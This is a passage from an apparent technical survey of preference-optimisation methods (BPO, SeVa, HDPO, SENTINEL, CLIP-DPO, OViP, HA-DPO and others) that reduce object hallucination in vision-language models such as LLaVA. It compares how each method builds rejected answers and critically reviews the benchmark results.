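Noise alone reduced hallucination in descriptions, but by less than injection did. Adding noise to injection reduced sentence-level hallucination by another 7.8 points, so the two kinds of negative are not fully redundant. The noise-only run scored slightly below the untrained model on POPE, although the paper reports that noise helps on every benchmark. All the trained versions also learned from the same correct answers, which may account for part of each gain.

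### BPO: noisy features and free writing

Pi and colleagues add Gaussian noise at a later stage than POVID, to the vectors that the visual encoder computes from the image. LLaVA then writes a whole answer from these noisy vectors, generating each word based on the words before it, so after a hallucinated "fork" it may describe the fork or add a spoon. These negatives read like real hallucinated answers, but they can stray much further from the correct answer than POVID's. Pi and colleagues generate them before training and score them against the clear image with the ordinary DPO loss.

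To find out whether the noise matters, they compared these negatives with answers that LLaVA wrote from the clear image. They measured the results on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general image understanding. A separate experiment used only the correct answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce them.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet total (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
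| DPO, negatives from the clear image | 32.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers | 33.3 |
| DPO, negatives from noisy features | 34.3 |
| Full BPO (noisy and injected negatives) | 36.8 |

Negatives from noisy features did better than negatives from the clear image, but nobody had checked the clear-image negatives for errors. Some were probably correct, and training against a correct answer can do harm. The comparison therefore doesn't show that provoked errors are better than real errors found by a checker. The noisy negatives also beat supervised fine-tuning by only one point, and the two results come from different experiments.

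Full BPO has a clearer advantage. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model to the level of the untrained 13-billion-parameter one on MM-Vet. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 45.9% to 31.9%, and the share of hallucinated mentions from 23.7% to 15.1%. During training, the log-probability of the negatives fell steadily while that of the correct answers stayed roughly constant, without the sharp drop that Cho and colleagues warn about.

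Fu, Xie and colleagues later tested the released BPO model on other benchmarks and found that it lowered LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR rate from 51.2% to 42.2% and raised AMBER coverage from 51.8% to 58.8%. When they asked for 800-word descriptions, however, 55.3% of BPO's descriptions contained a hallucination, against 45.1% for the original LLaVA. BPO's descriptions also covered more objects (65.1% against 54.4%).

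### Crops and other augmentations

Researchers call routine changes to a photograph, such as adding noise or cropping, augmentations. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) introduces SeVa, which uses five augmentations to make LLaVA-7B give worse answers, then trains the same model with those answers as the rejected responses. The chosen response is the model's answer to the original image, so SeVa needs no answers from humans or GPT-4V.

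This saves labelling but removes the guarantee that the chosen answer is right. If LLaVA wrongly mentions a fork when given the clear photograph and correctly mentions a plate when given a cropped version, training reinforces the error. An augmentation also provides no training signal if it leaves the answer unchanged, because the scores of two identical answers on the same image cancel. The paper concludes that hard negatives work best, which again supports using alterations of moderate strength.

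SeVa helps much more with questions than with descriptions. In Fu, Xie and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, SeVa raised the AMBER yes/no score from 74.5 to 84.1, but the sentence-level CHAIR rate also rose, from 51.2% to 54.6%. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, the CHAIR rate rose from 48.0% to 59.8%. The researchers attribute this to SeVa's training data, which consists mainly of questions. Sarkar and colleagues' results with inverted yes/no answers are consistent with this.

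*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (2024) applies a similar idea to descriptions. Its method, STIC, has a model describe unlabelled COCO photographs. The rejected descriptions come from corrupted images and misleading prompts. A second stage trains the model to use its own descriptions when it answers questions. The gains were larger on benchmarks whose images resemble the COCO photographs, so the choice of images matters as well as how they are degraded.

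### Hiding evidence and misleading the model

Fu, Xie and colleagues' own method, HDPO, provokes errors in three ways, each aimed at a different cause of hallucination.

**Hidden image tokens.** LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture as 576 tokens, and attention scores indicate how strongly the model uses each one as it writes. HDPO keeps only the 500 tokens with the lowest scores, so the model must write from the less important parts of the picture. Training on 6,000 pairs made this way lowered the sentence-level CHAIR rate from 51.2% to 48.2%, while training on 6,000 pairs made with heavy noise raised it to 62.8%.

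**Long continuations.** Long descriptions leave more room for error, so HDPO removes the last two sentences of a long, accurate caption and has LLaVA continue it, with an added phrase that encourages more detail. It repeats this three times. The image stays clear, and the errors come from extending a long text. Some continuations may be accurate, and the paper lists checking its negatives as an open problem.

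**False statements in the prompt.** HDPO uses GPT-4o mini to change details in a correct description, then places the false version before the question. The model's misled answer becomes the negative response. Training keeps the false text in the prompt, so the model learns to answer correctly despite it. In a test on 200 AMBER images with false text of this kind, HDPO reduced the share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 85.1% to 52.0%.

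Training on all three types of pairs lowered LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR rate from 51.4% to 16.6%. Fu, Xie and colleagues then removed one type at a time. Without the hidden-token pairs the rate was 28.4%, and with only the false-prompt pairs it was 51.2%, almost the same as without training. But the false-prompt pairs raised the yes/no score from 74.5 to 78.1. The long continuations, which involve no damage to the picture, appear to matter most for descriptions, at least in this order of removal.

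Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, provoke hallucinations in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models pay less attention to the image than similar models that answer directly, and a hallucination in the reasoning usually carries over into the answer. Each image has three negatives: the model's original output, its output when a random 30% of the image is masked, and its output when a prompt tells it to rely on its expectations and partly ignore the image. For the chosen response, a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, corrects the original reasoning.

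The misleading prompt shares a weakness with injection, because a model told to make something up is not trying to describe the picture. The measured benefit of the two provocations is also small. On Orsta-R1, one of the reasoning models, the full method lowered the sentence-level CHAIR rate from 40.7% to 35.3%, and the method without the provoked negatives lowered it to 37.0%. The test used 300 images, so the difference between the two versions is about five captions. Fang and colleagues removed both provocations together, so the result does not separate the effect of the masks from that of the prompt.

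### Do spoiled images produce the right errors?

The case for provoked negatives depends on the claim that noise strengthens a tendency the model already has. If LLaVA sometimes reports a nonexistent fork in a clear photograph because knives and forks often appear together, noise makes that error easier to collect. But a model can also hallucinate because it misreads small text, miscounts overlapping objects or loses track in a long description. Noise may cause errors in these cases too, but there is little reason to expect the same errors the model makes on clear images.

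A model that calls a bear a "person" under heavy noise probably identifies the bear correctly in the clear image, so a preference pair that rejects "person" mostly corrects a mistake the model would not make. DPO does not filter out such pairs, since it gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

The results so far support the claim for moderate noise only. POVID's noise stage reduced hallucination on clear images, which would be hard to explain if the errors made under noise were unrelated to real ones. Heavy noise made hallucination worse in the experiments by Fu, Xie and colleagues. A more direct test would count how many of the objects a model invents under noise also appear in its descriptions of the clear images. POVID and BPO report benchmark scores instead.

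One way to avoid the objection is to train on the altered image itself. The negative response then contains a real error about the image the model receives, whether or not the model would make that error on the original.

### Counterfactual images

HII-DPO does this by removing an object and leaving the rest of the scene intact. A kitchen without its sink still looks like a kitchen, so the model may mention a sink anyway. Yang, Guo and colleagues make the images and the training pairs as follows:

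1. GroundingDINO, an object detector that accepts any object name as text, finds objects from COCO's 80 categories in a photograph.
2. The program masks one type of object and runs the detector again, repeating this until the detector no longer finds it.
3. The model that will be trained describes the masked image ten times. The image stays in the set only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
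4. The model describes the remaining images sentence by sentence, and the detector checks every object it mentions.
5. The program pairs an accurate sentence with a hallucinated one that follows the same text, so the two answers have a shared prefix.

The DPO loss scores both answers against the masked image, so a sentence about a sink is false if the mask covers the sink completely, even though the original photograph shows one. Repeating the masking in step 2 cut the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench to 4.0%, from 9.2% with a single round. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the detector can still recognise a partly covered object, which puts wrong labels into the pairs.

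The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 52.7% on the same measure. HII-DPO also lowered its AMBER hallucination rate from 35.5% to 13.5%. These benchmarks use ordinary photographs, so what the model learned from masked images carried over to unmasked ones.

Careful pairing and checking explain much of the improvement on standard benchmarks, and most of the gain does not depend on finding images that mislead the model. When Yang, Guo and colleagues masked random objects and skipped step 3, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was still only 9.3%. SENTINEL, an earlier method that builds similar sentence pairs from unaltered images, reached 5.5%.

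Step 3 matters more on the paper's own test, which uses about 800 masked images that misled several models. LLaVA mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training. The rate was 38.8% after SENTINEL, 37.2% with random masking and 18.8% with the full method. The paper does not report AMBER coverage, and in its published examples the trained model sometimes describes less of the scene, which may account for part of the improvement.

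### Altering the input for both answers

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters images both to improve the chosen answer and to worsen the rejected one. It starts from the observation that a model may attend to the right part of a picture and still misread it. The method uses the model's attention to find the important region. The model then generates the chosen answer from the original picture plus an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer from the picture with the region partly erased. The DPO loss scores both answers against the original image.

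In a second set of pairs, the rejected answer comes from a noisy image. For the chosen answer, the method compares the model's word scores on the clear image with those on the noisy one and favours words that the clear image supports more strongly. It then discards pairs if either answer reads unnaturally or the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities falls outside a set range.

Training on the noise pairs scores both answers against the noisy image, so the image that caused the error is also the one used in training. But if the noise has hidden the plate, "a knife and a plate" is true of the original photograph while the model can't see the plate in the image it receives, so training on that pair rewards guessing. Light noise mostly avoids this problem because the objects are still visible.

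Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model beats the original by more than four F1 points on POPE when they add moderate noise to the test images. They also show eight correct answers about blurred pictures, but all eight are "yes". LLaVA is biased towards "yes", and F1 can reward that bias, so these results don't show whether the trained model sees better through noise or guesses more confidently.

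On clear images, P2-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on human-corrected answers from RLHF-V lowered it to 34.5%. In a separate comparison, the full method's rate was 29.3%. Removing the region pairs raised it to 34.7% and removing the noise pairs raised it to 33.6%, so each set contributed. Because the full method's rate differed between the two comparisons, the smaller differences Zhang and colleagues report need caution. Gains on newer models varied. The rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only from 39.1% to 38.2% on the 3-billion-parameter version.

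### Noise as a way to choose images

Noise can also help to choose which images to train on, without supplying any of the text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that many images in training sets are too simple to produce serious errors. They have the model describe each image twice, once clear and once noisy, giving descriptions $y$ and $\dot y$. They then score the image by how much the description gets worse:

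$$S = \frac{\text{PPL}(\dot y)-\text{PPL}(y)}{\text{PPL}(y)} + \frac{C(y,m)-C(\dot y,m)}{C(y,m)}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. $C$ measures how well a text matches the original image $m$. Xu and colleagues keep the 5,000 highest-scoring images out of 23,000. The rejected answer is the model's own description of the image, and the chosen answer is GPT-4V's correction of that description.

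Selecting the images helped only slightly. With ordinary DPO on 5,000 random images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentence-level CHAIR rate fell from 47.3% to 6.1%, and with the selected images it fell to 5.6%. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 51% with random images and 49% with selected ones, a difference of about two answers out of 96.

The score may also select the wrong images. A large change under noise can mean that the description depended on the picture, as a faithful model's should. If a model writes "fork" for both the clear and the noisy photograph, the score will be close to zero and the image will probably be left out, even though the model is relying on word statistics.

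## Finding errors in the model's own answers

Mined negatives contain errors that the model makes on unaltered photographs, so the main doubt about injected and provoked negatives mostly doesn't apply to them. The new problem is deciding which answers contain errors, usually without a human-written list of what the photograph shows.

### From samples to a pair

Most mining methods follow the same four steps:

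1. The model answers the same prompt about the same image several times. Random sampling makes the answers differ.
2. A program extracts the objects each answer mentions.
3. A checker, often an object detector, looks for each object in the image.
4. An answer with no detected error becomes the chosen response, and an answer with one becomes the negative.

Suppose the model describes the table twice, first writing "There are a knife and a plate" and then "There are a knife and a fork." The detector finds a knife and a plate but no fork, so the first sentence becomes the preferred response and the second the rejected one. Because the model wrote both, nobody has to write a correct answer, and the two sentences tend to share the same style and vocabulary and differ mainly in the fork.

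The procedure can go wrong in step 3 if the checker misjudges an object, and in step 4 if the samples are all correct or all wrong, so no pair exists.

### SENTINEL

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for hallucinations one sentence at a time. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 300 COCO images and found that it mentions fewer real objects and more invented ones as a description goes on. When they removed the invented objects from the second sentence, the later sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. Early mistakes seem to cause later ones, so they aim to prevent the first.

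The SENTINEL paper first tries to reduce object hallucinations without any training. The model writes five candidates for each sentence, a detector checks them, and the program keeps one without hallucinated objects before moving on to the next sentence. This cut the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 33.5%, but writing the extra candidates made the model much slower. The paper's training method, SENTINEL, uses the same check to build preference pairs in advance.

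**Sampling and extraction.** SENTINEL starts from about 4,000 Visual Genome images and ignores their annotations. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and a parser turns each candidate into triples. For example, "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" becomes (cat, is, little), (cat, is, black), (cat, sit on, chair) and (chair, next to, table). The program keeps the cat, the chair and the table. It discards the adjectives, the relations, and nouns for things that a detector could not locate, such as feelings, shapes and quantities.

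SENTINEL checks for each object with two similar detectors, GroundingDINO and YOLO-World. An object counts as factual if both detectors find it and hallucinated if neither does. SENTINEL ignores objects that only one detector finds. A sentence with a hallucinated object can serve as the negative, and a sentence with only factual objects can serve as the chosen response.

The program adds the chosen sentence to the description, then samples candidates for the next sentence, repeating this until the description ends. One image can therefore yield several pairs, each starting from text in which the detectors found no error.

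Among the faithful candidates, SENTINEL prefers sentences that mention an object already in the description. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 8,600 pairs built this way hallucinated in 4.3% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 4.6% when trained on 14,000 pairs whose chosen sentences mention only new objects. The test has 300 descriptions, so the difference is about one description.

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the preceding text $c$ treated as part of the input. Both responses share $c$ as a prefix, so its terms would cancel if it were scored. Peng and colleagues leave it out only to save computation and avoid rounding errors.

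Ending both answers after one sentence led to fewer hallucinations than pairing whole descriptions. In a comparison run with the same number of training pairs, each pair contained one whole description built from faithful sentences and another built from hallucinated ones. The hallucination rate was 10.1%, compared with 4.3% for the one-sentence pairs, probably because whole descriptions differ in many ways besides the error.

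SENTINEL greatly reduced hallucination and had little effect on general ability:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7B with SENTINEL | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13B with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, by response (lower is better) | 52.7 | 4.3 | 46.0 | 3.3 |
| Object HalBench, by mention (lower is better) | 28.0 | 2.6 | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| AMBER Hal (lower is better) | 35.5 | 14.6 | 31.9 | 11.7 |
| TextVQA (higher is better) | 58.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
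| MM-Vet (higher is better) | 31.0 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

It also worked on newer models, each trained on errors found in its own answers. The response-level rate fell from 15.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 15.3% to 2.3% on Qwen2-VL-2B.

The paper does not report AMBER coverage, so part of the gain could come from the model describing less. GPT-4o mini rated the trained model's descriptions as slightly more detailed (8.32 out of 10, against 8.21), but it was given only the text, so it could not tell real details from invented ones. In a published example, the original LLaVA and GPT-4V both mention a shower in a bathroom, but the trained model leaves it out.

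Peng and colleagues also varied the text that precedes each pair. The response-level hallucination rate was 4.3% when that text was free of detected errors, 8.6% when it was the model's most likely output, and 14.3% when it contained hallucinated sentences. This supports their view that the first error is the most useful one to train on. In another experiment, they had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of every pair in a different style while keeping the content. The rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, so in this test the model's own wording mattered little for hallucination, though the MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3.

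Mined pairs take little effort to produce, but each one reduces hallucination less than a human correction does. The hallucination rate was 39.0% with 2,000 SENTINEL pairs and 12.2% with 1,400 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V.

### How often a detector's "absent" is wrong

SENTINEL uses two detectors because a single one produces many false alarms, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose a model's answers mention 1,000 objects, of which 850 are in the pictures and 150 are not. A detector that misses 10% of the objects that are present and wrongly finds 5% of those that are absent would flag about 142 real hallucinations, but also 85 objects that are in the pictures.

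| Objects mentioned | Number | One detector finds nothing | Two independent detectors both find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the image | 850 | 85 | 8.5 |
| Absent from the image | 150 | 142.5 | 135.4 |
| Share of "absent" flags that are false | | 37% | 6% |

With one detector, 85 of the 227.5 flags are false, or about 37%. Most mentioned objects are real, so even a low miss rate produces many false flags. Training on them would teach the model to stop mentioning objects that are present. If the method flags an object only when both detectors miss it, it falsely flags 1% of real objects. The false share drops to about 6%, and the method still catches 135 of the 150 invented objects.

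The problem is worse for sentences, because a single false flag is enough to mislabel a whole sentence. If a sentence mentions four real objects, one detector will miss at least one of them about 34% of the time. Two independent detectors will both miss the same object about 4% of the time.

Real detectors make correlated errors. They tend to miss the same small, dark or half-hidden objects, and they train on overlapping sets of labelled photographs. In SENTINEL they also receive their words from the same parser, so if it extracts "setting" from "table setting", both will look for the wrong thing. If the second detector missed half of the objects that the first one missed, instead of a tenth, both would falsely flag 42.5 objects that are present, and about 24% of the flags they agree on would be false.

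In one comparison, using two detectors together roughly halved the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which was 14.3% with GroundingDINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO-World alone and 6.6% with both.

Peng and colleagues got the lowest hallucination rate, 4.3%, by ignoring objects the detectors disagreed on. The rate was 8.3% when they treated these objects as hallucinated and 10.3% when they treated them as factual. It is surprising that treating them as factual did worse, because in the worked example the object was real in 153 of the 167 cases where the detectors disagreed. Treating uncertain objects as factual should therefore do little harm, and treating them as hallucinated should do a lot.

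One suggested reason is that treating uncertain objects as factual lets hallucinations into the text from which later pairs start. Another possible reason is that real detectors report absent objects more than 5% of the time. A third detector, OmDet, often reported objects that were not in the image, and it gave the worst result of the three when used alone (19.3%). A wrongly detected object can put a hallucination into the chosen response, and training then makes that hallucination more likely.

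### Does DPO teach the model to use the text so far?

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, trained on SENTINEL's released pairs and argue that DPO makes poor use of the text that precedes each sentence, which they call an auxiliary caption. Accurate earlier text gives the model more information, so they expect it to prefer the faithful sentence more strongly when that text is there. They measure this with the Contextual Preference Gain (CPG). If $\Delta(c)$ is the DPO margin of a pair with the preceding text in the input and $\Delta(\varnothing)$ is the margin without it, then

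$$\text{CPG} = \Delta(c) - \Delta(\varnothing)$$

Among the models Ko and colleagues compared, those with a higher CPG hallucinated less. After training with DPO or two of its variants, however, most pairs had a CPG close to zero, which they call context blindness.

The name CPG overstates what is measured. The margin compares the model with its own reference model, so before DPO training the CPG is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on the preceding text. A value near zero after training means that DPO barely changed how the model uses that text. It is also unclear why the gap should be large, since a faithful model should reject a fork that is not in the photograph with or without the earlier sentences.

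The preceding text also matters during training. In the paper's own baseline, LLaVA was trained on the same sentence pairs without that text, and its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.4%, against 5.9% with it. Part of this gap probably arises because training without the preceding text teaches the model to answer "Describe the image" with a sentence from the middle of a description.

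Their method, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(c) \;-\; \lambda_c \log\sigma(\text{CPG}) \;+\; \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\varnothing)$$

The middle term rewards a larger CPG. The model could raise its CPG by performing worse when the preceding text is missing, so the last term also applies DPO to that case, which keeps the model preferring the faithful sentence.

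| Model and training | Object HalBench, by response (lower is better) | AMBER Hal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SENTINEL's loss | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, SENTINEL's loss | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Ko and colleagues describe the Qwen result as a 36% reduction, but on a test with 300 descriptions that is about three descriptions. Results for SENTINEL vary by more than that. On LLaVA, Peng and colleagues reported 4.3%, the HII-DPO experiments gave 5.5%, and Ko and colleagues' run gave 5.9%. C²-DPO is meant to improve on SENTINEL, but its 4.8% lies within this range.

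Tests of the individual parts gave mixed results. On LLaVA, adding only the CPG term left the response-level rate at 5.9%, and adding only the last term raised it to 7.1%. On Qwen, weakening the input by replacing the preceding text with text from another training example worked nearly as well as removing it. Removing the image or adding noise to it gave AMBER rates of about 18%, slightly above the 17.5% obtained with SENTINEL's loss.

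C²-DPO showed its clearest advantage over SENTINEL's loss when the preceding text was randomly masked during training with probability 0.5. The response-level hallucination rate on Qwen was then 8.4% with C²-DPO and 13.0% with SENTINEL's loss. C²-DPO may therefore be most useful when the preceding text is incomplete.

### Other ways to check an answer

**Detected objects from a fixed list.** Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, use CHAIR, normally an evaluation metric, to choose the training pairs. In their method, CHAIR-DPO, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and a detector for COCO's 80 categories lists the objects it finds in the image. Both answers are scored against this list, and the one with the lower object-level CHAIR rate becomes the chosen response, even if it also contains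 a hallucination.

Nearly 90% of the pairs had equal scores, and dropping them left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Keeping the ties and labelling them at random gave an AMBER hallucination rate of 17.2% after training, compared with 14.7% without them. The increase was small for so many random labels, probably because their effects largely cancel out.

CHAIR-DPO more than halved the untrained model's hallucination rate of 35.0%, but coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. With a higher $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the hallucination rate was 18.4% and coverage was 48.7%. The scoring rule encourages short lists, since an answer that names one real object and nothing else scores better than an answer that names nine real objects and one invented one.

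**Image-text similarity.** *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) ranks captions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It discards long captions, which CLIP handles poorly, and captions that score too low. It pairs captions of similar length whose scores differ by more than a set amount, and keeps the pair with the largest difference for each image. Small models from the MobileVLM-v2 family write the captions, so the negatives used to train LLaVA are another model's mistakes. The final set has 750,000 pairs, including 50,000 questions with a right and a wrong answer written by a language model.

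To test CLIP as a checker, Ouali and colleagues had GPT-4 add errors to 1,000 good captions and kept the false versions to which LLaVA assigned a higher probability than the originals. CLIP ranked the original higher in 83% of cases with an added object, but in only 59% for the hardest type of error, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The quality of the scorer matters. Training the smallest MobileVLM-v2 model with a strong version of CLIP as the scorer raised its overall AMBER score from 81.4 to 85.3, while a weaker version lowered it to 79.8.

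CLIP-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate from 36.4% to 16.6%, but coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.8%. On the two smaller MobileVLM-v2 models, the hallucination rate rose by about two points. These models already hallucinated much less than LLaVA but mentioned fewer than 40% of the objects, so LLaVA may have improved partly by learning to write sparse captions like theirs.

**Attention to the right image.** Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-DPO*, work on prompts with several images, where a model may answer a question about the second picture by describing the third. They create such prompts by adding unrelated images to ordinary single-image examples, either side by side, in a grid, or with one picture inside another. For each answer they measure how much of the model's attention to the images goes to the one in question:

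$$R(y) = \frac{\text{attention to the target image}}{\text{attention to all images}}$$

An answer becomes a negative when its $R(y)$ is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 for two separate images and 0.5 for four or five images. The chosen response is the dataset's reference answer.

An answer can be correct even if the model attended to the wrong place, so three filters remove doubtful pairs. They drop answers to which the model assigns very low probability, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and pairs whose answers are almost identical, such as "apple" and "apples". The filters remove only about 5% of the data, but LLaVA-1.5's average on five multi-image benchmarks rose from 40.4 to 43.4 with them and to 42.3 without them. Its average on seven single-image benchmarks barely changed (51.6 to 51.7). None of these benchmarks measures hallucination in descriptions.

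**The model's own probabilities.** Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, use no outside checker. They first fine-tune the model on reference answers, then sample several answers to each prompt. For each answer they compute how much more likely it has become since the previous version of the model, averaged over its tokens. They do this once with the image ($r_{\text{image}}$) and once without it ($r_{\text{text}}$), and combine the two:

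$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the negative. The penalty applies only when training has favoured an answer more without the picture than with it, which suggests that the answer rests on word patterns. For example, with invented numbers and $\gamma = 1$, an answer about a plate with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.3$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.1$ receives no penalty and scores 0.3. An answer about a fork with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.2$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.5$ is penalised, scores $-0.1$ and becomes the negative.

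IRIS repeats this in rounds with the updated model. It reports that 5,700 samples were enough to match or beat methods that used much more data and outside judges on important hallucination measures. The score can detect answers that ignore the image, but not answers based on a misreading of it. If the model mistakes a spoon for a fork, the image itself makes "fork" more likely, so the score doesn't reveal the error.

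Preference pairs mined before training go out of date as the model changes, so *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mines them during training. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a language model scores each against a reference answer. Two answers form a pair only if one scores high enough, the other scores low enough, and the gap between them is large compared with the spread of all 16 scores. If all the answers are poor, the reference answer becomes the chosen response.

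OViP also has a language model describe the scene in each negative response and an image generator draw it. If the response mentions a fork, the generated image shows a table with a fork. This image serves as a rejected image, as in CHiP, but it shows the model's own mistake instead of random damage.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, by response (lower is better) | AMBER Cover (higher is better) | Change in general accuracy, summed over four benchmarks |
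|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 50.0 | |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 26.6 | 48.9 | −3.9 |
| DPO repeated in rounds | 27.1 | 48.7 | −3.0 |
| OViP | 33.2 | 51.1 | +0.9 |

OViP left more hallucinations than ordinary DPO, but it was the only one of these methods to raise coverage and general accuracy. It adds continuous mining and synthetic images at the same time, so these runs do not show how much each contributed.

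### Errors that mining misses

A detector can confirm that a knife and a plate are in the picture, but it does not check how they relate. If the model writes "A knife is lying on the plate" and the knife is beside it, SENTINEL labels the sentence faithful because both objects are there. The false sentence can then become the chosen response. SENTINEL also misses a wrong count, such as "three knives" when there are two, and a wrong conclusion about objects that are all present. Its parser extracts relations and attributes, but the program discards them because the detectors can't verify them.

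SENTINEL nevertheless improved every category of AMBER's yes/no questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the F1 score rose from 82.4 to 88.7 on existence, from 69.9 to 74.8 on number and from 67.7 to 70.6 on relations. The training pairs do not target errors outside existence, so the gains there may come from a general change in how readily the model answers yes. Checkers that judge whole statements, such as OViP's language model or the vision-language model that scores answers in RLAIF-V, can in principle catch a wrong relation or count, though OViP's judge can do so only if the reference answer mentions that relation or count.

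Mining also has trouble with the errors a model makes most consistently. A pair needs one answer with the error and one without it. Suppose the model mentions a nonexistent fork with probability $p$ each time it describes a photograph, and makes no other errors. With $K$ independent samples, the chance of getting a pair is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

| How often the model mentions the fork | 2 samples | 5 samples | 16 samples |
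|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 80% | 32% | 67% | 97% |
| 95% | 10% | 23% | 56% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 15% |

CHAIR-DPO samples two answers, so a photograph that produces the fork 95% of the time yields a usable pair only one time in ten. The method drops pairs with equal scores, whether both answers make the same mistake or both are right. The training data therefore over-represents errors the model makes about half the time and mostly lacks the errors it nearly always makes.

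In their work on IRIS, Li and colleagues argue that errors shared by both answers do little harm, because DPO depends on the difference between the answers and can still help if the chosen one is usually better. They are right about the harm, at least when the error is in a shared prefix and cancels, but an error that cancels is not corrected either. If every sample mentions a fork that isn't in the image, training on the pair may change what the model says about the tablecloth but leave the fork as likely as before.

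OViP can still form a pair when all 16 samples for a prompt fail, because it has a reference answer to use as the preferred response. IRIS does something similar when it would otherwise discard an example, and MIA-DPO uses a reference answer every time. These methods need a person or another model to have already written a correct answer for the photograph, and that answer's wording will differ from the model's own.

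## Matching the negative to the chosen response in style, length and plausibility

When different writers produce the two answers in a pair, the answers usually differ in more than the error, and DPO responds to all of the differences. A realistic negative must therefore contain an error believable enough that readers can detect it only by checking the picture, and should otherwise match the chosen answer.

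A negative can match the chosen response in style and length without being plausible, and vice versa. Suppose the chosen answer is "There are a knife and a plate on the table."

| Rejected answer (invented) | Is the error believable? | Is the error the only difference? |
|---|---|---|
| There are a knife and a giraffe on the table. | No | Yes |
| What a cosy scene! A gleaming knife rests here, and beside it one can spot a fork. | Yes | No |
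| There are a knife and a fork on the table. | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, a model can lower its loss by avoiding chatty prose, which may leave the fork as likely as before.

### HA-DPO: a difference in style that broke the model

The first clear demonstration of the style problem came from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, the paper that introduced HA-DPO. Their pipeline has four steps:

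1. A vision-language model describes 2,000 Visual Genome images in detail.
2. GPT-4 compares each sentence with the image's human-written annotations, labels it as hallucinated, correct or impossible to judge, and corrects the hallucinated ones.
3. The original description becomes the negative and the corrected one becomes the chosen response.
4. GPT-4 rewrites both descriptions in three new versions each, with instructions not to change or add any detail.

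This gives 6,000 pairs of descriptions. GPT-4 also turns descriptions into questions with right and wrong answers, which adds about 10,000 pairs.

Zhao and colleagues added the fourth step because, as training on the pairs from step 3 went on, the model lost the ability to answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence. The negatives in those pairs were entirely in the model's own words, while the chosen responses contained sentences written by GPT-4. DPO could therefore widen the margin by favouring GPT-4's phrasing over the model's, whether or not a sentence was true.

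They measured the decay by the share of distinct four-word sequences in a description. MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, scored 98.0% before training.

| $\beta$ | Distinct four-word sequences, pairs from step 3 | Distinct four-word sequences, pairs from step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

Rewriting both sides prevented the collapse at every setting. Without rewriting, a high $\beta$ also prevented most of the collapse by holding the model close to its starting point, but this limits what the model can learn about hallucination. In a separate test of $\beta$, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 56.7% of the model's sentences at $\beta = 1.0$ and in 51.4% at 0.6. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gradients changed much more smoothly with the rewritten pairs. They do not report hallucination rates for the two kinds of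 pairs, so the comparison does not show how much more a model hallucinates after training on pairs with mismatched styles.

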